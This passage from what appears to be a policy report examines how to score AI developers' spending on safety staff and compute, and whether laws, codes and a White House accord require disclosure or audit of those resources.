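These scores are only rough, because a share of staff or compute isn't a share of a budget. Suppose a developer spends 70 percent of its research budget on compute and 30 percent on salaries, and safety gets 5 percent of the compute and 20 percent of the salaries. Safety then gets 9.5 percent of the budget. A scorer who looked only at compute would report about half that share, and one who looked only at salaries would report about twice it. The call by Bengio and colleagues covers ethical use as well as safety, so a developer could count work on privacy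 or fairness that falls outside most definitions of a safety team.

The one-third target is a judgement about priorities. Nobody has shown that a developer is safe at 33 percent or negligent at 25. A company with weak models may need much less than a third, while a company about to automate its own research might need more. The target is still a useful fixed point if the scorecard shows each developer's actual share next to its score, so that readers who think 10 percent is enough can ignore the target.

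A more serious objection is that spending is an input, not a result. A developer could put a third of its budget into research that leads nowhere, while a competitor solves the same problem with a small team and a good idea. Thezvi criticizes OpenAI on similar grounds. He thinks its alignment work is worth doing but mostly improves current and near-future systems, and was never a viable path to aligning superintelligence. If he is right, giving the same projects more chips wouldn't have achieved the pledge's goal. Rewarding amounts also encourages developers to relabel staff as safety staff.

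The usual reply is that the results people care about most can't be measured in time to prevent a disaster. Outsiders can test whether today's model refuses dangerous requests, but no test shows whether a method will control a system that doesn't exist yet. Resources are visible earlier, and they limit what a team can attempt. According to one of Kahn's sources, the Superalignment team published research on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

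The reply is stronger for low amounts than for high ones. If a developer gives safety 1 percent of its compute, readers can be fairly sure that it isn't running large experiments on alignment, whatever it says in public. If it gives safety 30 percent, they know only that it could be running them. So it makes sense to use amount mainly to expose neglect. Going from 1 to 5 percent should raise a grade a good deal, while going from 25 to 30 percent should raise it very little. Above some modest level, evidence about how models behave and whether safeguards work should decide the ranking.

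### Duties to publish and duties to resource

Developers can decline to provide figures on their safety resources for a scorecard, but a law can require disclosure. The closest laws and codes cover either publication or resources, and none requires a developer to publish the amount of those resources.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it on their websites and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and responds to incidents. It must also describe the internal governance that makes sure the developer carries out these processes, which a developer can do with an organization chart. The law doesn't require the framework to include staff numbers,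 budgets or compute for safety, so B and C could both comply fully and still be indistinguishable.

SB 53 would matter more if a developer volunteered a number, such as by promising in its framework to keep at least 100 people on safety. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or complies with its framework, so the state could enforce that promise, which no scorecard can do. The law may also discourage such promises, because a developer that promises only "sufficient" staff takes on much less legal risk.

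Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to allocate appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk, meaning very large-scale risk from the most capable models (Safety and Security chapter, Commitment 8). These include the three safety resources that scorecards leave out (human, financial and computational), as well as access to information. The company's management body oversees the allocation.

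But the code sets no minimum. Resources have to be appropriate to the risks from the signatory's models, so a company with more dangerous models should provide more, and the company makes the initial judgement. The code also doesn't require the company to publish the figures. A signatory can publish summaries of its safety documents, while fuller versions go to the EU's AI Office. The office could ask a company to justify its allocation, and would then know more than any scorer. Until the office publishes what it finds, a signature is evidence of a promise, so it belongs in the first of the three entries.

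*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit the growth of models' capabilities or the inputs to developing them. Such a limit could raise a developer's safety share without adding anything to safety. If a developer uses 90 units of compute for capabilities and 10 for safety, and the government caps the 90 at 40, the safety share doubles from 10 to 20 percent even though safety research still gets 10 units. A scorecard that tracked only shares would record a big improvement. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

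### Whether auditors would see the figures

Audits could provide the confidential check, since auditors can see records a company doesn't publish. Whether they examine safety resources depends on what they have to certify.

Illinois has passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier AI models. Nothing in that description entitles auditors to staffing or budget figures. An auditor checking a developer against its own safety commitments would need those figures only if the developer had committed to an amount, and few have, so it would be unwise to rely on these audits for headcounts.

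The federal plan, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary, and six companies signed it in September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to have its own team and an outside auditor watching over the safety of its models. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), outside auditors or evaluators have the narrower task of assessing whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and they report to a committee of the company's board. The quoted clauses don't mention budgets, compute or team sizes, and they contain no commitment to publish the reports. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the accord has no formal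 enforcement mechanism.

Companies also promise in the accord to "empower an internal team" that keeps the controls working. A team of two could be enough to meet this promise, as with the similar 2023 promise about trust and safety teams.

An auditor might learn part of the answer anyway, because it is hard to judge whether a monitoring system works without asking how many people read its alerts and how quickly they respond. That would give a rough headcount for monitoring, but not for alignment research, which could shrink to nothing without any control failing.

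OpenAI presents its agreements with the four outside assessors as part of its commitments under the accord, so they indicate what such access involves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list, which doesn't include budgets or staff numbers: model checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training), source code, data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with researchers. An assessor could ask a researcher how much compute the alignment team gets, but under Apollo's terms it couldn't publish the answer without OpenAI's attestation or independent proof.

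Thezvi argues that this falls short of the pledge Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators the same access as employees. Evaluators with that access could probably count the people on a safety team and might see how the company allocates its chips. Anthropic has said it wants independent evaluators to monitor its compute figures from inside the company. If it follows through, its safety compute would be the first of these resources to get anything like a confidential check.
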